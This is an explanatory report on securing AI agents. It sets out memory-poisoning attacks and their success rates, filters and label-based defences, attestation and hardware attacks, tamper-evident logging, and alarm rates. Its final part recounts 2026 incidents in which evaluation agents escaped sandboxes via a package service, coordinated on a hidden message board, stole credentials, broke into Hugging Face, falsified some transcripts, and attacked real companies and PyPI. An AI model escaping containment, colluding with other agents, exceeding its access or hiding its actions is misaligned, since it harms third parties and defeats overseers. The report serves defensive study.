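Dash and colleagues tested attacks in which the attacker controls only something the agent reads, such as a document or a web page. They ran their benchmark of 3,240 cases on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. False entries got into OpenClaw's memory in 34.25% of cases and HERMES's in 66.67%. Once stored, they affected a later session in 17.40% of cases for OpenClaw and 64.70% for HERMES. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

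Since the model was the same, the gap comes from the design of the agents. OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent runs a search. HERMES saves information more readily and loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. Both features help an agent remember useful things, but they also make it easier to poison.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, sent false information by e-mail and calendar invitation to agents with five memory designs, each run on four models. The agents stored it about 98% of the time and acted on it about 60% of the time. Their memories already held five simulated days of office work, so genuine memories protected them less than Sunil and colleagues' results would suggest. One likely reason is that the attackers worded their messages to resemble requests the user would probably make, and the test then used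 such a request.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) added an attacker's text to one tool result, then measured, over many later sessions, the share of tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. The figures below are for GPT-5.6 Luna. In the refined attack, a second model had improved the text for each memory system.

| Memory system | Basic attack | Refined attack | Longer, mixed work after about 48 ordinary conversations |
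|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21.0% | 44.0% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 15.3% | 46.3% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 7.9% | 21.0% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 20.4% | 29.8% | 5.3% |

The last column shows that a well-filled memory weakens the attack, because the false entry competes with more genuine ones. When Yang and colleagues ran the longer, mixed work without the conversations, every system did worse. But many runs can still go wrong when the rate per task is low. With Memora, 45.16% of the runs in the last column had at least one affected task.

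False information also spread within the memory. An agent that acted on a false note might repeat the claim in a new note describing what it had done. With the refined attack, between 37% and 63% of the sessions that retrieved false information retrieved at least one such copy. Deleting the original note may therefore not remove the false information.

### Filters for suspicious text

Many operators already run software that looks for prompt injection, but it can miss poisoned memories. Dash and colleagues tested four such detectors. The best, PromptArmor, uses a large model to inspect the text. It caught 84.44% of attacks with explicit signs, such as a command to remember something, but only 42.50% of those that looked like ordinary information. It wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. Retraining or adapting the detectors for memory poisoning brought little improvement.

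Torres and colleagues found an even larger gap, with PromptArmor catching 85% of their attacks when the wording was commanding and 6% when it was polite or descriptive. Such a detector looks for commands, and a false statement that host A is isolated doesn't contain any.

Their own defence, AM-Sentry, has a model rate each proposed memory before the agent saves it, and can screen memories again when the agent retrieves them. The middle of its three settings calculates a vulnerability score, V = t × (1 − o), where t rates the type of content and o rates how trustworthy its origin is, both from 0 to 1. It rejects any memory with a V of 0.6 or more. An instruction (t = 1) from an untrusted e-mail (o = 0.2) scores 0.8, so AM-Sentry rejects it. But plain facts have t = 0, so their V is 0 whatever their source. A memory must also score above 0.4 for usefulness, but one rated essential to future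 work gets at least 0.6, so the false note about host A would probably pass both checks.

The strictest setting checks whether an entry could change the agent's behaviour and rejects it if the risk is too high. On average, it let through 15% of attacks with three of the models, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B, which couldn't apply the longer checklist reliably. Adding the screen on retrieval cut the attacks' overall success rate to below 12% for the three models and to 20% for Llama. With the stronger models, answer accuracy on ordinary work typically fell by no more than 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

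These attackers didn't know about AM-Sentry, so they didn't try to get around it. Baek and colleagues found limited testing of defences against attackers who adapt to them in the studies they reviewed. *MemPoison* (2026), another benchmark, found that defences applied when an agent saves a memory work much less well once attacks go beyond plainly false entries. Some entries look harmless alone and do damage only in combination or in certain situations. AM-Sentry's results are promising but probably close to the best case.

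### Labels that follow the data

Filters judge a text by its content. An older approach judges it by its origin. In 1977 Kenneth Biba, a researcher at the MITRE Corporation, proposed a security model in which every program and piece of data has an integrity level. Under the strictest policy, a trusted program may not read less trusted data at all. A more flexible policy lets it read the data but lowers the program's own level to match. A result is then no more trustworthy than its least trusted input. If I(x) is the integrity level of x, a result r that depends on inputs x₁ to xₙ gets the level

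I(r) = min(I(x₁), …, I(xₙ))

Suppose the management service has level 2, the company's own network sensors have level 1, and any text that an outsider could have written has level 0. A note that combines a record from the management service with a user name from a failed login gets level min(2, 0) = 0. If closing an alert as "already isolated" requires evidence at level 2, this note isn't enough. Copies of the note inherit level 0, so repeating the claim doesn't make it more trusted.

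The rule is hard to apply to a language model, which mixes everything in its input. Nobody can easily tell which parts affected a given output, so the safe assumption is that all of them did. This leads to what researchers call label creep, where everything the agent produces after reading one web page drops to level 0, including conclusions unrelated to the page.

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, reduces the problem by separating planning from reading. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that a privileged model takes the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in restricted Python. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted data and extracts values from it, but cannot instruct the first model. An interpreter runs the plan and tags each value with its sources and the people who may read it. A policy checks the tags before every tool call and allows or refuses the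 call.

If the task is to e-mail a summary of the logs to the manager named in the ticket, text in a log can't add a step to the plan. It might still cause the quarantined model to extract the wrong address, but the tags let the policy block any e-mail to an address that came from a log.

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking, travel and messaging tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks while performing comparably on the tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) says that CaMeL lowers task success modestly and is much more secure than simpler defences, such as limiting the available tools or marking untrusted text.

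CaMeL is less suited to the incident agent, which often can't plan its next step until it has read the logs. CaMeL's quarantined model can still extract a false statement from them, and the tags help only if the policy covers decisions such as closing an alert.

FIDES, another design that its developers tested on AgentDojo, gives each tool call the labels of its inputs, so label creep can affect it. *Sightline* (2026) describes a method that estimates which inputs contributed to a call and keeps only their labels. In tests on AgentDojo, it removed more unnecessary labels than any of seven alternatives, but its lead over the best of them, which removed 38.3%, was not statistically significant. No attack got past the integrity policy, though the method wrongly dropped a few labels that marked an attacker's influence. An operator who uses such estimates gets a more useful agent but loses the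 certainty of Biba's rule.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) takes a different approach with ELBA, a system that labels data with who may see it and which sources influenced it. A sub-agent that has read an untrusted page can still call tools, but its labels restrict which calls it can make. This suits the incident agent better, because each step can depend on the last result. The paper compares ELBA with CaMeL on AgentDojo's messaging tasks. When ELBA ran without policies and failed at harmless tasks, it was usually because the model refused to do them, so those failures don't show how much the labels interfere with harmless work.

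### Simpler protections

An operator can get some of the same benefit without a new architecture. Abuadbba and colleagues recommend accepting critical evidence only if it has a signature or a verified record of its origin. But a signed log entry can still be false, since an intruder who controls host A may be able to sign entries with the host's key. The agent should therefore get host A's status from the management service that isolated it, and never from host A.

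The harness can also limit what the agent may write to memory. The incident agent might be allowed to record what it did and which logs it read, but not the status of a host or a reason to ignore alerts. Dash and colleagues recommend such precise limits because vague instructions to save anything important leave the decision to the model. They also recommend recording where each entry came from. The harness should record this itself, because a model can't reliably tell which input a statement came from.

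Expiry dates suit facts that change. A note about a host's isolation could expire after ten minutes, so the agent would have to check again. Sunil and colleagues propose lowering the trust in every memory as it ages. That helps against old poisoned entries, but the agent would trust a note that an attacker planted this morning more than a correct one from last month. They also found the trust threshold hard to set, because a strict one rejected every entry and a loose one missed subtle attacks.

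Keeping old versions of the memory lets staff restore it to a point before the attack, though they lose the genuine notes written since. To remove only the false notes, they need to know which notes the agent had retrieved when it wrote each new one. They can then find everything the agent may have based on the original false note.

Cross-checking works only if the second source is independent. Two summaries of the same log count as one source, and so do ten web pages that an attacker wrote. In one of Dash and colleagues' attacks, the false claim appeared several times in the agent's input. HERMES treated the repetition as a sign of importance and saved the claim in 85.17% of cases. A better check on db-3's logs would be the traffic records from the company's network equipment, which an intruder on db-3 can't edit. If the two conflict, the agent should report it to staff.

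### Using the open web

Under Biba's strictest policy, a trusted agent couldn't read a public web page. Even under the flexible one, reading a single page would bar it from any action that needs trusted input. Many useful agents read web pages all day, so operators who tried to enforce either policy everywhere would soon turn it off.

How much this restricts an agent depends on what the agent does after reading. A research assistant that only writes reports for a person is barely affected, because none of its actions need a high level. An agent that books hotels has to act on what websites tell it, but the user can limit the damage from a false price by setting a maximum price and a list of acceptable sellers in advance. For other tasks, the quarantined model can return a value in a narrow format, such as a date or a yes or no. The value may still be false, but it can't contain an instruction.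 A person can also raise the level of a particular fact after checking it.

The incident agent needs the web to look up unfamiliar addresses, and an attacker might gain from a false answer. The agent may propose cutting off payroll if a reputation service wrongly lists the payroll server's main contact as malicious, or ignore the theft if the service wrongly lists the thief's server as harmless. The operator could let outside information raise an alert's priority or prompt another query, but require trusted evidence to lower the priority or isolate a host. Attackers could still waste the staff's time with false alarms, so the harness would need to limit how many alerts a single outside source can raise in a day.

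## Proving which software ran and what it did

The harness runs the checks on memory and incoming data, along with many of the other controls. If an intruder replaces it with a version that skips them, the altered copy can still present valid tokens and pass for the incident agent. The management service therefore needs evidence of which software is running on the agent's machine before it isolates a host. Afterwards, staff need evidence of what the agent did.

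### Measuring each component at start-up

A computer starts in stages. Its firmware starts the operating system's kernel, and the kernel starts other programs, including the harness. In a measured start-up, each stage hashes the next one before running it and sends the hash to a register in a protected chip, often a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Software can't write a value of its choice to the register. It can only have the chip combine the old value with a new hash, and only a restart clears the result:

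new value = H(old value || new hash)

Here H is a hash function and || joins two values end to end. Real hashes are too long to calculate by hand, so suppose H turns two numbers, a and b, into the last three digits of 37a + 11b + 5, and each component is two bytes long. The kernel's bytes are 61 and 8, so its hash is 350, the last three digits of 2,350. The register starts at 0.

| Component | Bytes | Hash | Register afterwards | Register if the kernel's second byte is 9 |
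|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 20, 45 | 240 | 645 | 645 |
| Kernel | 61, 8 | 350 | 720 | 841 |
| Harness | 33, 70 | 996 | 601 | 078 |

Changing the 8 to a 9 changes the kernel's hash from 350 to 361, and the register from 720 to 841. The harness is unchanged, but its hash now combines with a different old value, so the final result is 078 instead of 601. With this toy function, an attacker could easily find a harness that brings the register back to 601. Nobody knows a practical way to do that with SHA-256, a standard hash function with 256-bit results.

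The register's final value shows that something changed but not where, so the machine also keeps a list of the individual hashes. Anyone can check the list by repeating the calculation and comparing the result with the register's value.

Measured boot only records what loads, so an altered kernel still runs. The record also leaves out scripts that the agent writes later, unless the machine is configured to measure them. Nothing measures the first boot stage, so it belongs to the trusted computing base.

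### Checking a machine from a distance

Remote attestation lets another computer check these measurements. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a paper on managing the identities of AI systems, takes its terms from the internet's standards body, the IETF: the attester is the machine under examination, the verifier judges its evidence, and the relying party acts on the verdict. Suppose the incident agent's machine has restarted and needs the secret key with which it requests tokens:

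1. The machine creates a temporary pair of keys and asks for the secret. The verifier replies with a random number, the challenge.
2. The protected chip signs a report containing the register's value, the random number and a hash of the temporary public key.
3. The verifier checks that a genuine chip signed the report, that the random number is the one it just sent, and that the register's value is on its list of expected values.
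4. If everything matches, the key service, which is the relying party, encrypts the secret with the temporary public key and sends it.

The random number stops an intruder from replaying a report that the machine produced before the break-in. The temporary key ensures that only the machine described in the report can decrypt the secret.

Every update to the kernel or harness changes the final value, so staff also have to update the list of expected values. The company's build system can supply the new values together with its build provenance. If staff install a patch without updating the list, the agent gets no key. They also need to remove old values, because otherwise an intruder can start an old version with a known flaw and still pass the check. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) names an up-to-date list as one of the things the evidence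 depends on, along with the hardware and its maker's attestation service.

### Hiding data from the machine's operator

On an ordinary cloud server, whoever controls the hypervisor can read the incident agent's memory, including its alerts and tokens. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware feature that prevents this. The processor encrypts the protected memory and blocks even the host's operating system and hypervisor from accessing it. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. All three can also produce signed attestation reports.

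The host can still see when the virtual machine runs, how much data it sends and where, and can switch the machine off. A TEE also doesn't protect alerts once the harness sends them to a model on another company's ordinary servers.

Nvidia offers a similar feature for GPUs, the processors that run most large models. A protected virtual machine checks the GPU's attestation report and then exchanges encrypted data with the GPU, which blocks the host from accessing the weights and prompts in its memory.

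Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, measured how much a TEE slows an agent and raises its server costs. They ran OpenClaw in an AWS Nitro Enclave with a guardrail, a program that checks the agent's messages. Generating replies took 25% and 38% longer on the two datasets, and running the guardrails took 28% and 30% longer. Producing an attestation report added about 100 milliseconds, and checking one took 5 milliseconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for an ordinary one able to run OpenClaw, or about $138 instead of $7.50 over a 30-day month. A company could easily afford this for one agent, but the added expense might be significant for a thousand.

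These delays come from encryption and from relaying network traffic in and out of the enclave. The model, GPT-5.1, ran elsewhere as an outside service, so the figures don't measure how much running on a protected GPU slows a model down. That slowdown probably depends on how much data passes between the processor and the GPU. A large model that computes for a long time on a short prompt should lose proportionally less speed than a small model that constantly exchanges data.

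Jin and colleagues also trust Amazon's hypervisor to measure the code correctly. Their setup protects users from a dishonest agent developer but not from Amazon.

### Attacks on the hardware

In 2025 and 2026 researchers broke several of these protections. Each attack depended on an assumption that turned out to be false.

| Attack | What the attacker must control | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|
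| Battering RAM, 2025 | The server's motherboard | A memory address always leads to the same place |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | The operating system and a memory slot | Encrypted memory reveals nothing to someone watching it |
| DDRop, 2026 | The server's software and, briefly, a memory slot | Memory returns the latest value written to it |
| Fabricked, 2026 | The host's software | The security processor sets up the protections correctly |
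| Mior, 2026 | The hypervisor, the firmware and an add-in card | The security processor's data goes to main memory |

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) used an interposer, a small board that sits between a memory module and its slot and records the traffic. Server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data in the same place always looks the same when encrypted. This helped Intel raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte, but it also let the researchers recognise repeated values and work out a secret key used to prove that the machine is genuine. With that key, they could sign false attestation reports for software running with no protection at all. They could also present an Nvidia attestation report from a different computer as their own. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up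 at about $170,000.

The DDRop attack uses an interposer, a device placed between the processor and its memory, that costs under $200. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the interposer silently discards some of the processor's writes, so the processor later reads old data that still decrypts correctly. The researchers used this to overwrite the start-up measurement of a virtual machine on Intel's TDX, so that a machine they controlled could pass as a trusted one.

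Intel and AMD consider physical attacks outside the scope of the protection they promise. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position on Battering RAM and a related attack, WireTap. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation for TEE.fail, and its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* says the same about another report involving access to the motherboard. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel says an update can't change how existing processors encrypt memory.

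That position is reasonable for a customer who trusts the data centre's staff and mainly fears remote intruders. It is less useful to a customer who bought the feature to avoid trusting the operator. KU Leuven (2025), the university behind Battering RAM, names maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible sources of physical access. A genuine signature doesn't show where a machine is or who can open its case. Chuang and colleagues therefore suggest verifying that the hardware is in a secure cloud facility, or accepting only specific processors known to be in safe places.

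Fabricked and Mior are harder for AMD to dismiss, because an attacker who controls the host can carry them out without opening the server. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, redirected traffic inside the processor during start-up, so the security processor's protections were not in place and it did not detect the failure. They could then read and change a protected virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation reports. The method worked every time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*.

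The fix for Fabricked doesn't stop Mior, a separate flaw. XCA's *Mior* (2026), the researchers' own summary, describes how they redirected the security processor's reads and writes to a device they controlled. The start-up checks passed, but critical memory protections were missing. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that all 1,000 attempts to access a protected machine's memory succeeded, though they were all on one processor model. In another test, a malicious virtual machine produced attestation reports that described a harmless one. Skyfall, disclosed the same week, let a hostile host recover a disk-encryption key from a test machine.

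AMD lists a firmware fix for Mior dated 12 August 2026 and planned to supply server makers with a further update in December. A verifier should therefore require a minimum firmware version as well as the expected software. Customers depend on their cloud provider to install the updates, and some may have to stop sending secrets to a server until the provider has installed them.

### Correct software, wrong action

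Attestation shows that a machine loaded the expected software, but not that the agent's actions are right. If an attacker plants a line in a log, the expected harness passes it to the expected model, and the agent then isolates the payroll server, the machine's attestation report will look the same as if isolating the server had been the right decision.

Jin and colleagues tested whether tampering would invalidate a proof that a guardrail ran. They altered a line of guardrail code in 10 trials, the attestation report in 100 and the agent's reply in another 100, and verification failed every time, as it should. But one of the guardrails detected only 54% of unsafe messages, so it could miss an unsafe message even when the proof that it ran was valid. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising such a proof as proof of safety.

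Their design also loads the developer's private agent after the measurement, so the attestation report doesn't identify it. If that agent could run commands inside the enclave, it might bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest loading only text, such as prompts, after the measurement. For the incident agent, which writes scripts, the equivalent is to keep the harness in the measured environment and run the scripts in a separate sandbox.

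*Who Governs the Machine?* describes the Trusted Agent Platform, which puts several agents in one protected virtual machine and combines their measurements into a single identity. This saves resources, but all the agents depend on the same virtual machine for protection. *AI Identity* (2026) describes CrossGuard, which lets agents on Intel and AMD hardware verify each other. Even an accurate measurement of an agent wouldn't reveal whether it had just read something false.

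### Logs that reveal tampering

To find out what the agent did, staff need logs that an intruder can't change unnoticed. The start-up calculation works for this too. If each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, the entries form a chain:

hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n − 1 || contents of entry n)

Suppose entry 41 in a log records a refused request to isolate payroll, and entry 42 records a second attempt along with the hash of entry 41. If someone changes "refused" to "approved" in entry 41, its hash will no longer match the one stored in entry 42.

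An intruder who controls the whole log can repair this by recalculating every hash from entry 41 onwards. Deleting the last few entries is even easier, because the shorter chain is still consistent. Either change is detectable only if someone else holds a recent hash. If the agent's machine sends its latest hash to a separate log server every minute, an intruder who arrives at 10:42:30 can rewrite only the entries made after 10:42 without being noticed.

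A saved hash can reveal that entries were deleted but can't restore them, so the harness should send the entries themselves to a log server as it writes them. The agent's credential should let it add entries to the server but not change or remove any. If the server is unreachable, the harness should block drastic actions and store records of minor ones to send later. An alarm should also go off if entries unexpectedly stop arriving, since an intruder may have stopped the logging program.

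Hashing can't stop an altered harness from writing a false entry, such as one saying it refused a request that it actually sent. The network proxy, the log store and the management service should therefore keep their own records for staff to compare. If the harness lists 12 outgoing connections and the proxy lists 13, the extra one needs an explanation.

Arora and Hastings (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI Systems*, add accountability to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and include logs that nobody can alter among their controls. Their framework is conceptual and doesn't specify what each entry should contain. For the isolation of db-3, an investigator would need roughly the following:

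| Record | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Copy 17 of the agent, the analyst it acted for, the token's number | Whose authority did the agent use? |
| Tool call | Isolate db-3, requested at 10:42:07 | What did it try to do? |
| Inputs | The alert and the log entries given to the model | What had it read? |
| Result | Management service confirmed isolation at 10:42:09 | Did the action happen? |
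| Policy decision | Allowed by the isolation rule, with the approver's name | Why did the harness permit it? |

The log should include the agent's inputs, even though they take up the most space, because without them an investigator can't tell whether the agent followed a planted instruction or misread a table. It should also include refusals, since a series of them may show an agent looking for a way around a block. The log should record secrets only by identifier, so that people who can read it can't use them.

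Linking an attestation report to these records lets an investigator identify which version of the harness wrote them. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) proposes such a link, built on the IETF's attestation standards.

### Rare events and false alarms

Logs help with prevention only if someone acts on them in time. OpenAI, for example, discovered its agents' July 2026 break-in late. Automatic alarms can shorten the delay, but because serious events are rare, most alarms are false even when the detector is good.

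Anthropic's review of its own test runs in 2026 found 6 bad runs among 141,006. Suppose an alarm catches all six and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 141,000. It will raise 141 false alarms, for a total of 147. The chance that any one alarm is real is

6 / (6 + 141) ≈ 4%

At 15 minutes each, staff would spend almost 37 hours checking the alarms to find six bad runs. The result depends heavily on the false-positive rate:

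| False-positive rate per run | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,410 | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 141 | 4% |
| 0.01% | 14 | 30% |
| 0.001% | 1.4 | 81% |

The rate also has to be measured per run. If a detector checks each action separately with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and a run has 100 actions, about 9.5% of harmless runs, or about 13,400, will set it off, assuming the errors are independent.

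One way to reduce the number is to set fixed limits on what an agent may do. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, a system for agents on shared scientific computers. It monitors an agent's system calls and compares them with a signed profile, which lists the files, network addresses and tools the task needs and limits how much data the agent may use. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the agent down, withdraw its access to files, or suspend or end its job. It records its decisions in a tamper-evident log.

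AEGIS detected all four types of attack in the tests and raised no false alarms on the harmless workflows. Detection typically took under a second, which is still long enough to send out a password. The limits alone had a 75% detection rate, and Li and colleagues needed a second set of rules, which look for known attack patterns, to reach 100%. An attack that stays within the limits and follows no known pattern could therefore get through.

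A test without false alarms is also weaker evidence than it sounds. A detector with a true false-positive rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of raising none in 3,000 harmless runs. It would take about 70,000 harmless runs to show with 95% confidence that false alarms would not outnumber the six real ones. Profiles can also cause false alarms. AEGIS can have a language model write the profile from a task description, and if the model leaves out a folder the task needs, every harmless run will violate the limit.

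Another of its rules raises an alert when one agent writes to a location and another reads from it soon afterwards. This can reveal two agents passing stolen data, but agents that legitimately share a project folder would probably trigger it constantly unless the operator made exceptions.

A second check can remove many false alarms if it uses different records and is independent of the first. If a proxy flags an unusual upload, the harness could check the backup service's records for a scheduled backup of the same size. A check that wrongly confirms only 1% of false alarms would reduce 141 of them to one or two, but it might also dismiss a real alarm.

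The response to an alarm can also account for the uncertainty. Pausing 141 harmless runs out of 141,006 may be acceptable in order to stop six bad ones, especially if staff can resume the harmless runs within minutes. Deleting the runs or revoking every agent's credentials would need stronger evidence. Even a pause interrupts the incident agent's investigation, so a staff member should take over whenever an alarm pauses that agent.

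## How containment failed in the incidents of 2026

On 27 June 2026 a monitoring tool at OpenAI detected a scan of the company's research network. Responders traced it to a test of models' hacking skills and saw that agents in the test were passing messages through a shared service. The staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. Two weeks later, agents in later runs of the same test broke into Hugging Face.

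Hugging Face published accounts in July and OpenAI published a technical report in August, so outsiders can see how each control failed. Both companies were describing their own mistakes. Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research also studied the agents' behaviour, but they did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

### The package service

The test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to exploit a specified software flaw. OpenAI ran it without the filters that normally block such requests, to measure the models' full ability. Each agent had its own container and no direct internet access. Agents installed software through an internal package service, JFrog's Artifactory, which downloaded packages from public registries.

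The package service had internet access, which the agents lacked. By 26 May, agents in training runs had found a way to make the service send requests to other addresses, a type of flaw called server-side request forgery. An operator who checks only the allowlist misses this indirect route through an allowed service.

On 9 July an agent gained administrator rights on the virtual machine that held its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, but the agent then reached the internet through the package service.

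Some other research workloads could read web pages through a controlled cache. On 26 May, agents in one of these workloads found six Hugging Face user tokens exposed on the internet. The agents used the tokens to create a repository and run a small relay program on Hugging Face's site, so a route meant for fetching pages also let them publish content. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this episode to the July break-in.

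### Messages in shared storage

The agents ran in separate containers, but all of them could write to the package service's storage with the same credential. On 12 May an agent that was missing a file left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, and they came to use the storage as a message board. They didn't need to exploit a software flaw, because OpenAI had given them the credential and permission to write.

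OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July and removed the shared credential from new workloads. On 8 July agents started a new board by putting messages in folder names. This took only the permissions needed to install packages, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. About 1,200 of them used the main board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Agents on the board could see each other's discoveries. On 10 July, one agent posted 14 Hugging Face user tokens it had found in a public dataset. The next day, the first credentials from Hugging Face's production systems appeared on the board 26 minutes after they leaked.

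Separate storage for each run would have prevented this, as would a mirror that was read-only for agents and fetched nothing on demand. Either would also have made package installation slower or less convenient, which is presumably why OpenAI shared the service.

### Credentials and patches

The shared credential originally gave agents limited access to the package service. On 26 June they exploited a flaw in how the service renewed tokens to gain administrator access, then created their own administrator accounts. On 13 July they exploited another flaw to steal the key the service used to sign its tokens.

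Deleting the extra accounts did not invalidate the stolen key. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found the key where the earlier agents had left it, in a part of the service's cache that anyone could read, and used it to make new administrator tokens.

Several of the flaws were zero-days, so OpenAI had no patch to install. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, notes that the release notes for a later version of Artifactory list eight CVEs. But the Linux kernel flaw that agents used to escape a container on 19 July was already public. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, criticises OpenAI for rebuilding the package service without patching a flaw that had been known for weeks. The escape let the agents reach the underlying machine and move through connected systems. On the same day, agents read 956 secrets from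 OpenAI's secrets manager, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

Narrow permissions did stop some of the agents. At Hugging Face, an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol obtained temporary credentials for one production machine. The credentials let it read information about that machine, but Hugging Face's systems refused its requests for a wider list of machines and for stored secrets.

### Inside Hugging Face

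Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the attack began in the software that processes uploaded datasets. A malicious dataset caused a processing worker to run code, and the agents then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters (groups of machines managed together).

By OpenAI's count, its agents ran code on 41 production workers. They gained administrator rights on at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on a single worker to having high-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. They also tried to change Hugging Face's source code, but their proposed change never reached production.

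Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's investigators, who grouped the roughly 17,600 actions into about 6,280 clusters. Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told the magazine that every destructive request to the cloud provider used a mode that only simulates the effect. That probably limited the damage, but Hugging Face could not have counted on it.

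Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets, and its published packages were clean. Business Standard's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* reports that the only customer content accessed was ExploitGym solutions, held in five datasets. OpenAI's later report also mentions private files from another benchmark, CyberGym, including one of 731 megabytes.

### Signals that came too early to be understood

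OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before 20 July, when it connected its own agents to the break-in:

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May, approximately | An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access | The activity continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected the network scan | Staff on call let the test continue |
| 4 and 5 July | The package service crashed under the agents' traffic | Responders found the administrator-level compromise and rebuilt the service |
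| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in | OpenAI asked the next day whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving identities | Responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |

The July rebuild came closest to preventing the attack. OpenAI blocked the vulnerable paths in the service and restricted what agents could request from it. Three early attempts to get out through the rebuilt service failed. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight UTC on 8 July agents reached the public internet again. The repair resembled a denylist because it blocked known routes but left the agents connected to a complicated service with internet access.

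OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the significance of the message board at the time. Together with the sightings in May and June, the crash was evidence that agents were organising to get around their restrictions, but someone who saw only a crashed server would have had good reason to restart it.

The attack on Hugging Face's production systems ran from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July. Hugging Face, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, detected it that week with only its own records to work from. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace some credentials, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

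OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it tested this on a known case, after learning what to look for. The records also need protection from the agents. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see.

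### What the two companies changed

Hugging Face closed the two routes that let a dataset run code, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It then began replacing secrets more widely as a precaution, and tightened the rules on which programs its clusters will start. A serious alert now pages a responder within minutes, any day of the week.

Hugging Face's investigators tried to analyse the attack log with commercial language models, but the models refused because the log was full of attack commands. The investigators instead used GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on Hugging Face's own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from going to another company. Hugging Face advises others to have such a model ready before an incident.

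On 20 July OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages. It blocked ExploitGym, required a microVM for every workload in the affected environment and at first denied all outgoing connections. It later removed the package service from that environment. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model that had driven most of the attack.

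The longer-term design restricts network access at both the sandbox and the surrounding cluster, and bars high-risk code from reaching the internet even indirectly, except for a cached service that some work needs. OpenAI also now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. On 27 June, staff had left the test running because they were unsure about the alarm.

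### Anthropic's open connection

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records for similar behaviour. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

These agents could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment. Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that ran the environment, had misunderstood each other about internet access. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they had none, but the connection was open. The models' task was to break into fictional companies and find a hidden piece of text, with no limits on where they could look.

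In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. It extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour. It ran on 15 real systems, including a security company's scanner, whose credentials it stole. In the sixth run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

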